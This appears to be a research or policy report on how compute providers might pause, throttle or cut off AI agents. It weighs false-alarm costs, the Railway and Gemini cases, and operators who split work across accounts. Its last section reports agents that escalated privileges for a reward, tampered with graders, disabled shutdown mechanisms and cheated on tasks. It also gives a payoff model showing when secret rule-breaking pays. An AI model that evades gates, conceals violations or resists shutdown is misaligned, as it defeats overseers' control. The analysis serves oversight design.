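The $5,000 is probably the least reliable figure. With the 0.01% rule, cutting off stops being the best response if it costs an innocent customer more than about $57,000. One interrupted session would cost much less than that, but cutting off a whole company would cost more. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites an Uptime Institute survey in which 57% of operators said their latest major outage had cost over $100,000. At $100,000 per innocent customer, the threshold for cutting off would be 62%, and throttling would be the better response under both rules. Haranas also cites an average of $1.85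 million an hour for high-impact business outages, which would raise the threshold to 97% after one hour.

### The Railway suspension

Railway rents out a platform on which other companies run their programs and databases, and has about three million users. The platform runs partly on Railway's own machines and partly on AWS and Google Cloud. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's main account. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) gives a minute-by-minute timeline of the outage.

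| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures |
| 22:19 | Engineers discover that Google Cloud has suspended the account |
| 22:29 | Railway regains access, but its machines are stopped and its disks unreachable |
| 22:35 | Programs on AWS and Railway's own machines start to become unreachable |
| 23:54 | All disks are ready, but the network is still down |
| 01:38 | Customers' traffic flows again |
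| 02:47 | GitHub starts limiting Railway's requests |
| 04:00 | The dashboard and the main interfaces work |
| 06:14 | Railway moves from repair to monitoring |

Railway was locked out for about 19 minutes, counting from the first failures, but the outage lasted about eight hours. Lifting the suspension did not restart anything, so disks, machines and networking each had to be recovered separately. Railway was still waiting for Google to confirm whether the delay was on its side.

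The programs on other clouds never stopped running. Railway's network needs an up-to-date list of where each program is, and the software that supplies this list ran on Google Cloud. The network kept a temporary copy, so programs on AWS and on Railway's own machines stayed reachable for a while. When the copy expired, the network could no longer direct visitors to those programs. At the worst point, nobody could reach any program on Railway in any region.

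Google's explanation is incomplete. Sharwood (2026) reports in *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage* that Google confirmed the suspension to Railway, but Railway's contacts at Google were confused. Angelo Saraceno, a Railway engineer, told Sharwood that Google's support team took an hour to engage, and suggested that Railway had somehow triggered an enforcement rule. The hour is hard to reconcile with Railway's timeline, which shows access restored seven minutes after Railway filed an urgent ticket, though Saraceno may have meant help with the recovery.

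InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* says that Google had published no reason for the suspension. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) comes closest to giving Google's side, but names no source for it. It reports that Google had found a surge of abuse across many accounts, mostly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. Khanduri and De Arkland agree that the action hit many accounts but say that Google contacted no customers beforehand. The suspension may have happened because some of Railway's customers were mining and the rule attributed their activity to Railway, but neither company has said so.

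The Stack (2026) reports that Railway spends about $2 million a month with Google Cloud. A person reviewing the account before the suspension would probably have realised that cutting it off would affect many other businesses.

After the outage, Railway's systems sent GitHub a burst of retried requests, which set off GitHub's limit. GitHub started refusing some of them, which blocked logins and new builds. A harmless customer recovering from one false alarm can easily trigger another automated rule.

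### Work broken off halfway

A provider might stop an agent that is moving records between databases after it has deleted the originals but before it has written the copies. Stopping it then could cost far more than the $5,000 in the model, which is an average.

The simplest remedy is for the provider to warn the agent and its operator five minutes before a pause, which would let the agent finish its current step and save its plan. But a harmful agent would get the same five minutes, and one making 200 paid requests a second could make another 60,000 in that time. Notice is therefore better suited to slow harm, such as a bill that grows by a few dollars a minute.

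Freezing the agent and keeping its state needs no notice and can cost an innocent customer much less than cutting it off. If a person reviewed each frozen agent within half an hour, a mistake might cost the customer $200 instead of $5,000. Freezing would then be better than throttling whenever the probability of harm was above 0.32%, so it would be the better response even with a 1% false-alarm rate. The daily cost would fall from $5.8 million to about $2 million, or to about $3 million if the reviewers wrongly released one harmful agent in ten.

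The difficulty is finding enough reviewers. At ten minutes a case, 10,094 alarms would keep about 210 people busy for an eight-hour shift, while 195 alarms would need about four. The 210 reviewers' wages would be small compared with the savings, but they would see about 105 harmless agents for every harmful one, and people who do that all day tend to start approving everything.

A freeze also has to be reversible in practice. Google Cloud kept Railway's data, but Railway still needed hours to get its services running again. Providers should regularly practise resuming frozen agents and restoring the disks and network connections they depend on.

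### One rule, many customers

A false-alarm rate is an average, so it doesn't show when the false alarms happen. A rule that wrongly stops 100 customers every day has the same yearly average as one that makes no mistakes for 364 days and then wrongly stops 36,500 customers at once. The second rule is much worse, because a team that can review 195 alarms a day would need about six months to review them.

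In July, a billing error at AWS gave customers absurdly high bill estimates. iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates* attributes the error to an update of the software that estimates bills. CNews' *Облачное подразделение Amazon выставило клиентам счета на триллионы долларов* (2026) adds that customers received messages saying they had exceeded their limits. Had those limits been tied to a gate, it would have slowed or cut off compute for all of these customers at once.

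A trial run, in which the rule only logs what it would have done, catches many such faults before they hurt anyone. Railway might have appeared in the log, and someone might have asked why. A trial also shows what flagged agents do when nobody stops them, which a provider can't observe once it enforces the rule. It is therefore one of the few good ways to measure the false-alarm rate.

But harmful agents also keep running during the trial. In the worked example, a day of logging with the 0.01% rule costs about $9 million more than a day of cutting agents off. Throttling the flagged agents during the trial would save about $3.8 million of that, but would make their behaviour less informative. A trial's results can also go out of date. A spending rule that passed its trial in June would still have failed in July, because the fault was in the billing data.

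The provider can guard against this by limiting how many customers a rule may stop in an hour without a person's approval. The limit would also slow the response to a real wave of attacks. If TechRadar's account is right, Google faced such a wave in May, and a limit would have protected Railway but let some miners run for longer.

### Critical services

A few customers can account for most of the cost of false alarms. Suppose one innocent customer in 1,000 costs $10 million to cut off, because a hospital or an emergency line depends on the account, and the rest still cost $5,000 each. The average cost rises to about $15,000, and the threshold for cutting off a customer rises from 7.7% to 20%. A provider that had measured its costs on a few hundred ordinary customers could easily miss these rare, expensive cases.

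Cloud outages with other causes show who a mistaken shutdown could affect. In November 2026 a Microsoft outage disrupted police departments, schools and governments, according to Haranas. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, because Google staff had left a setting blank. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) says the fund would have lost all the data it kept on Google Cloud if it had not had a backup at another company. The deletion also reached the fund's copies in a second Google region.

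Customers could register critical services in advance, and the provider could promise to do no more than throttle them until a person approved a stronger response. Some attackers would register too, so the provider would have to check the claims. Registration would also miss services hosted through another company. Railway was Google Cloud's customer, and Google had no obvious way of knowing which programs on Railway's platform people urgently needed.

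Critical services can protect themselves by keeping a backup and a way to run on another provider. This costs money all year round, and Railway's experience shows that a single forgotten dependency can defeat it. InfoQ reports that Railway's customers couldn't download their database backups during the outage because the dashboard and the programming interface were both down. One customer made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud.

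### The Gemini quota case

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an alarm was false. In July 2026 a small Polish taxi-dispatch company posted *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026) on a Google developer forum. Only the company's account is public, and Google may well disagree with parts of it.

The company says a single credential was used to make 1,041,183 requests to Google's Gemini models in 90 minutes on the night of 10 July. The requests cost about $155 a minute, while the project had spent $72 on Gemini in all of June. The company says it had created the credential about 18 months earlier to try out another Google product and had not used it since. At 02:35 UTC, Google's systems automatically cut the project's quota, and the requests stopped. The company received notice at 03:15, when everyone there was asleep.

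Google's security staff wrote that the project might have been compromised and used to break the terms of service, for instance by reselling access. They warned of suspension within 24 hours. Billing reviewers later found no evidence of abuse or unauthorised activity and refused to cancel the charge.

If the security staff were right about the compromise, the alarm was accurate and the quota cut helped the company, which was the victim, though it came too late. At $155 a minute, a cut after ten minutes would have kept the bill to about $1,550. If the billing review was right, the requests were legitimate, and Google restricted a paying customer and threatened to suspend it over a false alarm. The company's evidence points to theft, but the company admits that it first described the credential inaccurately, which may have misled the billing review.

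A provider that measures its false-alarm rate has to decide whether to count this case as a false alarm. It would do better to have one team, with access to all the logs, decide both what happened and who pays. That would prevent contradictory letters, but the team could still decide wrongly, and a thorough review could easily take longer than the billing cycle. Putting the charge on hold until the review is over, as the company asked, would be a sensible default.

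Reducing one quota was a much better first response than suspending everything. The company runs its live dispatch service on Google Cloud, so a suspension could have done far more harm.

### Alarms set off on purpose

Somebody who wants to hurt a company could steal one of its keys and use it for something that looks abusive, so that the provider, under its rule, cuts off the company's agents. The attacker doesn't need the computing or pay for it.

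Stolen keys are not hard to get. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, Railway's account of a break-in that October, say the intruder decrypted stored secrets from as many as 100,000 customer workspaces. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports about $740,000 of unauthorised AI use with the stolen keys. The thieves apparently wanted to use the AI models, but they could have used the same keys to get their victims suspended.

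Against this attack, the provider should block the credential and leave the rest of the account alone. In the Gemini case, blocking one forgotten credential would have ended the requests without affecting any taxis. This works less well if the company's main service uses the stolen credential, because blocking it also stops the service.

An attacker without a key could hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads, much as an intruder could provoke a program under pH. The agent really is dangerous while it follows them, so the provider is right to pause it even though the operator has done nothing wrong. A freeze limits the damage to the operator, but the agent may read the same page again as soon as it resumes. The provider therefore has to tell the operator what the agent was reading when its behaviour changed, if the provider can see that.

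Attackers can also use false alarms as cover. Axelsson notes old security advice that burglars should tackle an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. An attacker could provoke harmless alarms for a week and start the real attack once the staff had stopped looking. A provider should therefore hesitate to raise a threshold just because the latest alarms were false.

### Appeals and compensation

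Google says it normally emails cloud customers a warning that explains how to fix the problem, and may suspend a project if its owner doesn't respond in time. In 2024, Google promised on its help page that a team member would review an appeal within two business days. That is at least six times as long as Railway's outage lasted, so an appeal that takes this long can correct the record but comes too late to prevent the damage.

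Customers with good connections can get help much faster. *Google mistook a developer for a bot and locked him out* (El Khyat, 2026) reports that Google suspended the account of Noah Dunnagan, an engineer at Railway, on 28 November 2026. His post about it drew millions of views, a member of Google DeepMind promised to fix the problem, and the account was back within a day. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) points out that most people have only the appeal form.

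Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said that it had nothing to do with AI use. It blamed a system that looks for hijacked accounts, and promised to let more users restore their own accounts with a code sent by text message. This is quick and inexpensive, but a code proves only that somebody has the phone, so it would help a provider that suspects the account was stolen but not one that suspects the operator.

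Sharma also reports that Google says it normally responds to misuse of Gemini by warning the user and then disabling only that service. A narrow response makes an appeal less urgent, because the customer can keep working in the meantime. By contrast, another developer, Ed Andersen, described how a freeze on his Google payments account stopped his advertising income, which in turn led to his YouTube channel being suspended from the programme that pays its creators.

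Compensation could make up for losses that an appeal comes too late to prevent, but it often doesn't reach the people who suffered them. After the May outage, youngsuk-kim asked Railway for credits or a refund in *Formal Request for Compensation Regarding the Recent Service Outage*. The first reply came from an automated assistant that had no information that the outage was ongoing. Railway's staff later apologised and explained that only customers with an enterprise contract could get credits for downtime.

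Providers sometimes compensate customers for abuse they fail to stop. In 2023 Google Cloud offered customers of its premium security service up to $1 million if it failed to stop thieves from mining cryptocurrency on their accounts (Fortune, 2023). A provider that pays for missed abuse but not for wrongful suspensions has a reason to suspend too readily. Suppose it bears all of the harm it fails to prevent but only a tenth of the cost to innocent customers. It would then lose less by cutting off a session than by throttling it whenever the chance of danger exceeded about 0.8%, instead of 7.7%. With the 1% rule, it would save money by cutting off all 10,094 sessions flagged each day, while its customers lost $50 million.

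Compensating wrongly suspended customers for all their losses would bring the provider's threshold back to 7.7%. The provider would need to verify those losses, though, and some customers might provoke a suspension to claim compensation. A fixed payment for each hour of wrongful suspension would be easier to administer, but it would give far too little to a company like Railway and too much to someone whose agent had been idle.

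## Splitting work to stay below a threshold

A rule that rarely stops honest customers can still miss a harmful job if the operator divides it among several accounts, sessions or providers so that each part looks small. This is called workload splitting. If a provider acts when an account uses more than 100 units of computing a day, ten accounts can do 1,000 units of work a day without triggering the rule. The provider has a record of all 1,000 units but no reason to add them up.

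The best-documented cases involve access to AI models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. They wanted the answers for distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one.

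According to *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 台灣產經新聞網, Anthropic told two US senators in June about an even larger campaign. It said people linked to Alibaba had held over 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts in 45 days. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which anyone using a chatbot at work could easily reach. A daily limit per account could hardly have stopped the campaign without also stopping ordinary users.

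Anthropic is accusing its competitors here, but the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*.

### Four ways to divide a job

What a provider needs to know depends on how the operator has divided the work.

| How the operator divides the job | What would reveal the whole job | Who has to share information |
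|---|---|---|
| Over time, in one account | A total over weeks as well as days | Nobody, because the provider has the records |
| Over many sessions in one account | The sum of all the sessions | Nobody |
| Over several accounts at one provider | Evidence that the accounts belong together | The provider's own billing and security teams |
| Over several providers | The customer's identity and usage at each one | Competing companies, or a body they all report to |

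Splitting a job over time slows it down, so it doesn't work for a job that has to run at 1,000 units a day. Heim and colleagues think a single provider can fairly easily detect a training run that a customer has spread across the provider's data centres, but that detection is much harder when the customer uses several providers.

A provider can catch some of those cases by measuring the rate of use as well as the total. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations, a former US reporting threshold, would take 90 days on about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. If a developer moved the run to a new provider every nine days, each of the ten providers would handle only a tenth of the operations but would still see 60,000 accelerators working at once. If all ten ran their parts at the same time, each would supply only 6,000 accelerators, so both the total and the rate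 would stay low at every provider.

### Ten accounts or fifty

Suppose a job needs 1,000 units a day and the threshold is 100 units per account, so the operator needs at least ten accounts. Suppose also that each account has a 5% chance of revealing its link to the rest, perhaps through a shared payment card. If these chances are independent, the chance that the provider discovers a group of *n* accounts is

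1 − 0.95^*n*

This is about 40% for ten accounts and 92% for fifty. The provider could therefore lower the threshold to 20 units, which would force the operator to use fifty accounts.

The lower threshold also flags more honest customers. Suppose the provider has 100,000 of them, of whom 1,000 use more than 100 units a day and 8,000 use more than 20. Lowering the threshold from 100 to 20 would flag 7,000 more of them. If ten operators were splitting jobs in this way, the lower threshold would expose about five more operators, with roughly 1,350 extra false alarms for each. That might be acceptable if the provider only asked flagged customers to confirm their work, but not if it suspended them.

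The 92% figure depends heavily on the accounts being independent, which is unlikely because one person or program usually sets them all up. An operator who hides one account well will probably hide the others well too. The table compares the simple calculation with two alternatives.

| Assumption | Ten accounts | Fifty accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Every account has a 5% chance | 40% | 92% |
| Half of operators are careful (1% per account), half careless (9%) | 35% | 69% |
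| Every pair of accounts has a 0.1% chance of revealing a link | 4% | 71% |

In the second row, the average chance per account is still 5%, but the provider catches nearly all the careless operators with fifty accounts and only about 40% of the careful ones. The third row is for a provider that finds links by comparing accounts with one another. Ten accounts form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225, so the operator's risk grows much faster than the number of accounts. Forcing operators to split their work further helps the provider in all three rows, but by very different amounts.

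A provider can also discover split work late, or stop little of it. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but the campaign came to over 13 million exchanges. Anthropic also describes proxy services that resell access to its models and replace each banned account with a new one. One of them ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. A provider that finds one account in such a network has to trace the others quickly, or the job will continue.

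### The law against splitting deposits

Banks have dealt with the same problem for decades. US financial institutions must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the government, a threshold the Treasury set in 1972. A customer could avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on each of two days. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that since 1987 banks have had to add up transactions they know to be by or for the same person on the same business day. Since the 1990s they have also had to report deposits that look deliberately split.

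Splitting deposits to avoid a report, known as structuring, is a separate crime. Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a person commits the offence only if they meant to evade the report. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison, or ten if the offender was also breaking another law or moved over $100,000 in a year as part of a pattern of illegal activity. The IRS, the US tax agency, notes that the government can seize the money even if its owner earned it legally.

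It's hard to tell how well these rules work. Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports in ten years, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through the main government portal. Nearly all the agencies with direct access told GAO that the reports were important to their investigations. But these figures don't measure how many people split deposits undetected, or how many the law deterred.

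Inflation has made the threshold much stricter. GAO calculates that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023 dollars, and that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports each year by at least 90%.

The US government has also deliberately lowered the cash-reporting threshold in some places. An order from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes office, required money services businesses in 30 postcode areas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200 (FinCEN, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). A later order requires certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions starting at $1,000 (Blankenship, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, 2026).

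In the same month, the Treasury was considering higher thresholds for banks generally. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury might also take into account how long a bank has known a customer. A compute provider could similarly give new accounts a lower threshold than old ones. Fifty new accounts would then be much less useful for splitting a job, though old accounts would become more attractive to thieves.

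The clearest evidence about the structuring law shows whom it hurt. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), by the inspector general who oversees the IRS, examined a sample of 278 investigations in which the source of the money was clear. In 91% of them the money was legal, and its owners typically ran restaurants, jewellery shops or petrol stations. ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017) adds that 231 cases also involved no tax violation. The government took $17.3 million in those cases, or about $75,000 per case.

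Many of these owners may still have broken the law, because structuring is a crime whatever the source of the money. But the IRS had meant the programme to disrupt criminal enterprises. Its investigators generally relied on the pattern of deposits and seized the money before asking the owner about it. In 54 cases the owner gave a reasonable explanation, and in most of them TIGTA found no evidence that anyone had followed it up. This was partly because the Justice Department had encouraged "quick hits", which took less time than cases against drug traffickers. In October 2014 the IRS stopped pursuing legally earned money in all but exceptional circumstances.

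A compute provider could forbid splitting in its terms of service, but it would have the same difficulty proving purpose. A shop that takes about $9,000 a day and banks it every evening looks like one that is avoiding the report. Similarly, an operator may keep an agent at 95 units a day because the job needs 95 units, or because the provider published the limit and the operator sensibly stayed within it. The provider should ask the operator about the usage and check the answer before it acts.

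### Douceur's Sybil result

Adding up one party's work requires knowing which accounts belong to that party. This is difficult because one party can pose as many, which Douceur called a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), he studied peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers cooperate without a central server. He proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

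One of these assumptions is that everyone has similar resources. Suppose a network tests whether ten participants are separate by making all ten solve a hard puzzle at the same time. A party with ten times the computing power of an ordinary participant can solve all ten puzzles and pass as ten people. If the network tests participants one after another, even a modest computer can pass repeatedly. The assumption is especially weak when anyone with money can rent more computing power by the hour.

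A compute provider can be the authority for its own accounts, but no authority covers all providers. Creating one would not be enough. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the authority must ensure each party gets exactly one identity, which in practice takes a manual or in-person check, and must also find and cancel stolen identities.

### What the countermeasures cost

Providers have five main countermeasures. The ratings below are rough judgements.

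| Countermeasure | Cost in privacy | Cost to competition | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on customers | Providers store identity and ownership documents | Hard on small providers and new customers | High if it covers every account |
| Identifiers for agents | Companies could follow an agent across services | The issuer could shut out rivals | Low within one company, high between companies |
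| Limits on each customer's total | Little beyond billing records | Hard on resellers | Low once ownership is clear |
| Linking accounts by payment or behaviour | Providers analyse every customer | Favours providers with the most data | High, with constant updates |
| Sharing between providers | Records reach other companies | Rivals may learn who buys what | High, including legal work |

Identity checks work best on a few large customers. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing from the checks banks make on high-risk clients, which can include an intelligence report on who ultimately owns a company. Such checks are reasonable for a customer renting thousands of accelerators but far too much for one running an agent that costs $75 a day. Heim and colleagues also expect little harm to competition, because their scheme covers only workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more. That reason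 would not apply if everyone who runs an agent had to be checked.

Lighter checks make fraud easier. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its sign-up routes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification there. This presumably makes it harder for honest students and small companies to get access.

An identifier for each agent would let a provider add up that agent's work across many sessions. Cloudflare is testing agent identities that would allow this, because its gateway verifies them. Without that feature, the gateway accepts whatever label a company's program sends. That is fine for a company tracking how much each of its own agents spends, since it has no reason to falsify the labels. But an operator who is splitting a job could register ten agents as if they were unrelated. An identifier helps against splitting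 only if the issuer ties it to a customer whose identity it has checked.

A limit on each customer's total is the simplest of the five, because the provider only has to add up the accounts it knows about. But such a limit can easily treat unrelated people as one customer. One large bank told GAO it had seen cash reports with more than 750 parties, and investigators said big combined reports can mix unrelated transactions. A platform like Railway would look like one enormous customer to its cloud provider. The provider could instead require the platform to apply the limit to each of its users.

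Linking accounts by behaviour has had some success. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests in coordinated bursts. It traced Moonshot's accounts by matching request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Many of the prompts were harmless on their own, and the pattern became clear only when variations on them arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, so work split across ten accounts would leave much less to compare.

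Comparing accounts also produces false links. A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs to compare, so even an error rate of one in a billion would wrongly link about 500 pairs. Agents built with the same popular framework may send almost identical prompts for unrelated customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to look out for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, but the accounts of a company that has just bought subscriptions for fifty engineers could do the same.

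The same advisory recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing there was anything to appeal.

Sharing information between providers can help detect split work that no single company can detect alone. The agencies report that the Chinese companies deliberately spread their work over several providers and switched automatically when one route closed. They recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud companies and the resellers between them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes another coordinated campaign, which began in July. 台灣產經新聞網 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already work together against such campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Observations from other companies also helped Anthropic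 identify who was behind some of the accounts it found.

Heim and colleagues warn that sharing details of customers' work could expose commercial secrets and break antitrust law. Providers could reduce this risk by sending a neutral body only a coded customer number and a usage total, and only for totals above some minimum. The body could then alert the providers when a customer's combined total was too high, without telling them where else the customer had bought computing. But the coded numbers would match only if the customer had used the same identity with every provider. Someone with ten false names would appear as ten small customers, so providers would also need reliable identity checks.

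### Which jobs can be split

Distillation is easy to split because each exchange with the model is useful by itself. The DN42 agent's planned scan would also have been easy to split, since each machine could have scanned its own range of addresses. Other jobs need coordination between their parts, which itself uses compute.

Suppose each account in the earlier example has to spend 20 units a day exchanging results with the others. With a threshold of 100, each account has 80 units left, so the operator needs 13 accounts instead of ten. With a threshold of 25, each has five units left and the operator needs 200 accounts. At 20 or below, no number of accounts is enough. A low threshold is therefore much more effective against work that needs close coordination.

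Training a large model is the clearest example. Heim and colleagues argue that each new generation of models needs roughly ten times as much computing as the last. If a government set its threshold just above the current generation, a developer would have to divide the next model's training among more than ten providers. They think it would be very hard to find that many with enough capacity, and harder still to use them all unnoticed.

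This is a good argument about training, but most agents don't train models. An agent's work is often small enough to fit under almost any threshold, and its parts may need to exchange only a few lines of text. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, separate test runs pooled their work through an improvised message board. Such messages could reveal that agents are working together, if the provider can read them.

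Legitimate work by teams of agents also looks like a split job. A company may have one agent plan a large software project and hand parts of it to fifty others, which start together and send similar requests. Many companies also keep separate cloud accounts for testing and live services, so that a mistake in one can't damage the other. Conversely, Cloudflare describes companies whose engineers all share one key, which makes dozens of people look like a single heavy user.

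Honest companies seldom have a reason to hide that their accounts belong together. A provider could let customers declare linked accounts and give the group one combined limit, set high enough for a normal team. Close coordination between accounts that haven't been declared as linked would then be better evidence of splitting. It still wouldn't be proof, because fifty students doing the same assignment would look much the same.

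### Other countries, private hardware and stolen accounts

A provider's rules apply only to its own customers. Heim and colleagues warn that if only one country imposes strict oversight, risky projects may move to countries with looser oversight, and some governments may welcome the business. They discuss selling advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar rules. This restriction could work for large clusters while the United States and its allies control the supply of such chips, but an agent can run on a few ordinary machines almost anywhere.

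Even AI companies in the same country set different limits on whom they serve. In July, OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent because US export rules did not cover Singapore, according to 台灣產經新聞網. Anthropic refuses to serve foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

An operator who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware has no compute provider. Heim and colleagues mention a register of advanced chips, which would require sellers to report each sale and transfer. This could help a government find a warehouse full of accelerators, but it is unlikely to help find a few second-hand graphics cards in someone's flat. The agent still needs an internet connection to do anything beyond the operator's own machines, so the internet provider could quarantine the operator, as the European provider did with customers whose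 cameras were infected.

Stolen accounts get past identity checks because each one belongs to a real person or company that passed them. They also have different payment cards, so the provider may find no financial link between them. A single break-in, like the one at Railway in October, can expose far more accounts than the fifty in the example. The provider is most likely to notice the theft through a sudden change in how an established customer uses the account. But if the thief adds only 20 units a day to an account that normally uses 60, the change may look like an ordinary busy week, and the owner may not notice it until the bill arrives.

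## How gating changes what agents have reason to do

Operators can adapt to a provider's rule, for example by spreading a job over fifty accounts. An agent might also adapt, without anyone telling it to. If it needs compute to finish its task, can predict what triggers the gate, and can change what the provider's signals show, it has a reason to behave better or merely to look better, since either will keep it running.

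Almost any task gives an agent a reason to keep running, even if it has no desire to survive, because it can't finish the task once it is shut off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes this point with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

### What the agent knows about the gate

An agent with no information about the gate has no reason to change its behaviour, and agents don't seem to detect limits they aren't told about. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents between 10 and 100 uses of each tool. For an agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, raising the limit from 10 to 100 improved accuracy on a set of hard questions only from 10.3% to 12.6%. The agent often stopped early because it concluded that it had found the answer or was stuck.

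Liu and colleagues then showed the agent its used and remaining budget after every tool response. With only 10 uses, it reached 12.8% and cost 31% less than the uninformed agent with 100 uses. But it cost about 30% more than the uninformed agent with the same 10 uses, because knowing the limit made it use its allowance more fully.

Agents can also use fewer tokens when they know about a limit. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) had agents write and revise code for 70 programming problems under two conditions. In one, the agents had no token limit and up to six rounds of revision. In the other, they had 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and saw a running count of both. With these limits, the agents used 90% fewer tokens, an average of 3,461 instead of 34,606. They solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

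It's hard to say how much of this saving came from knowing the limit, because the limits also differed. Token use varied widely in the unlimited runs, so a few runaway runs probably account for most of the saving. In another of Ye and Tan's experiments, an agent with a stated budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system halted it.

The evidence on agents trained under a gate is indirect and comes mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which describes how training rewarded models for getting around obstacles. One agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. It earned a reward for this, and similar probing became more common over the training run.

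A compute gate could train an agent to evade it, even if the agent doesn't know the gate exists. If runs that evade the gate finish and earn rewards, while runs that trigger it earn nothing, training will favour whatever the successful runs did.

### Testing the premises on current models

Cutting off an agent's compute ends its work, so the first premise clearly holds for a cut-off. The premise is weaker for a mild limit. Ye and Tan's agents used a tenth of the tokens and still solved nearly as many problems, so an agent may have little to gain by evading such a limit.

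The second premise is doubtful even for an agent's own use of its budget. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to estimate, at each step of a task, how much more of their budget they would need. The tasks included puzzles, web research, software repairs and running a warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the models underestimated more often than they overestimated. On runs that eventually failed, they usually still predicted success after using 60% of the budget, and predicted failure only in the last fifth.

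*AllocBench* (2026) found that leading models could divide a budget sensibly in an abstract exercise but failed when they had to decide whether building a reusable tool was worth the resources. Predicting when a behavioural gate will limit its compute should be even harder for an agent, because it would need to know the provider's rule as well as its own plans.

This may not last. Stronger models have since replaced the ones Lin and colleagues tested, and training can help. When the researchers trained a small model on examples, its accuracy at predicting whether it could finish within budget rose from 25.5% to about 90%.

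The third premise depends mainly on who records the signals. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents even tried to plant malicious code in the program that graded them, but none of the tampering attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents tried to fool human reviewers.

An agent that has a reason to cheat won't necessarily do so. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) checked whether pairs of agents sharing a computing cluster cheated, for instance by altering the other agent's jobs or sending it fake system messages. The cheating was concentrated in one model, although the others had the same opportunity. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reports that METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol trying to cheat so often that METR couldn't confidently measure its abilities. Researchers have also found that some models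 will disable or work around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, sometimes despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

A tighter gate could encourage cheating by making honest work harder relative to cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks that contained an optional shortcut, and judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as cheating. The rate fell with larger datasets, possibly because they made the honest solution easier to find. Prompts that stressed valid methods did not reliably reduce cheating, so a provider shouldn't expect a warning in the agent's instructions to be enough.

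### Heavier penalties and concealment

Suppose an agent gains 3 units of value by breaking a rule and keeps them even if the provider catches it. The provider catches it half the time and imposes a penalty of *L* units. Breaking the rule is worth 3 − 0.5 × *L* on average, so any penalty above 6 deters the agent.

Now suppose the agent can spend 1 unit on concealment, which cuts the chance of detection to 10%. Breaking the rule secretly is worth 2 − 0.1 × *L*, so the penalty *L* must exceed 20 to deter it.

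| Penalty | Obey | Break the rule openly | Break it secretly | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | Break it openly |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | Break it secretly |
| 10 | 0 | −2 | 1 | Break it secretly |
| 24 | 0 | −9 | −0.4 | Obey |

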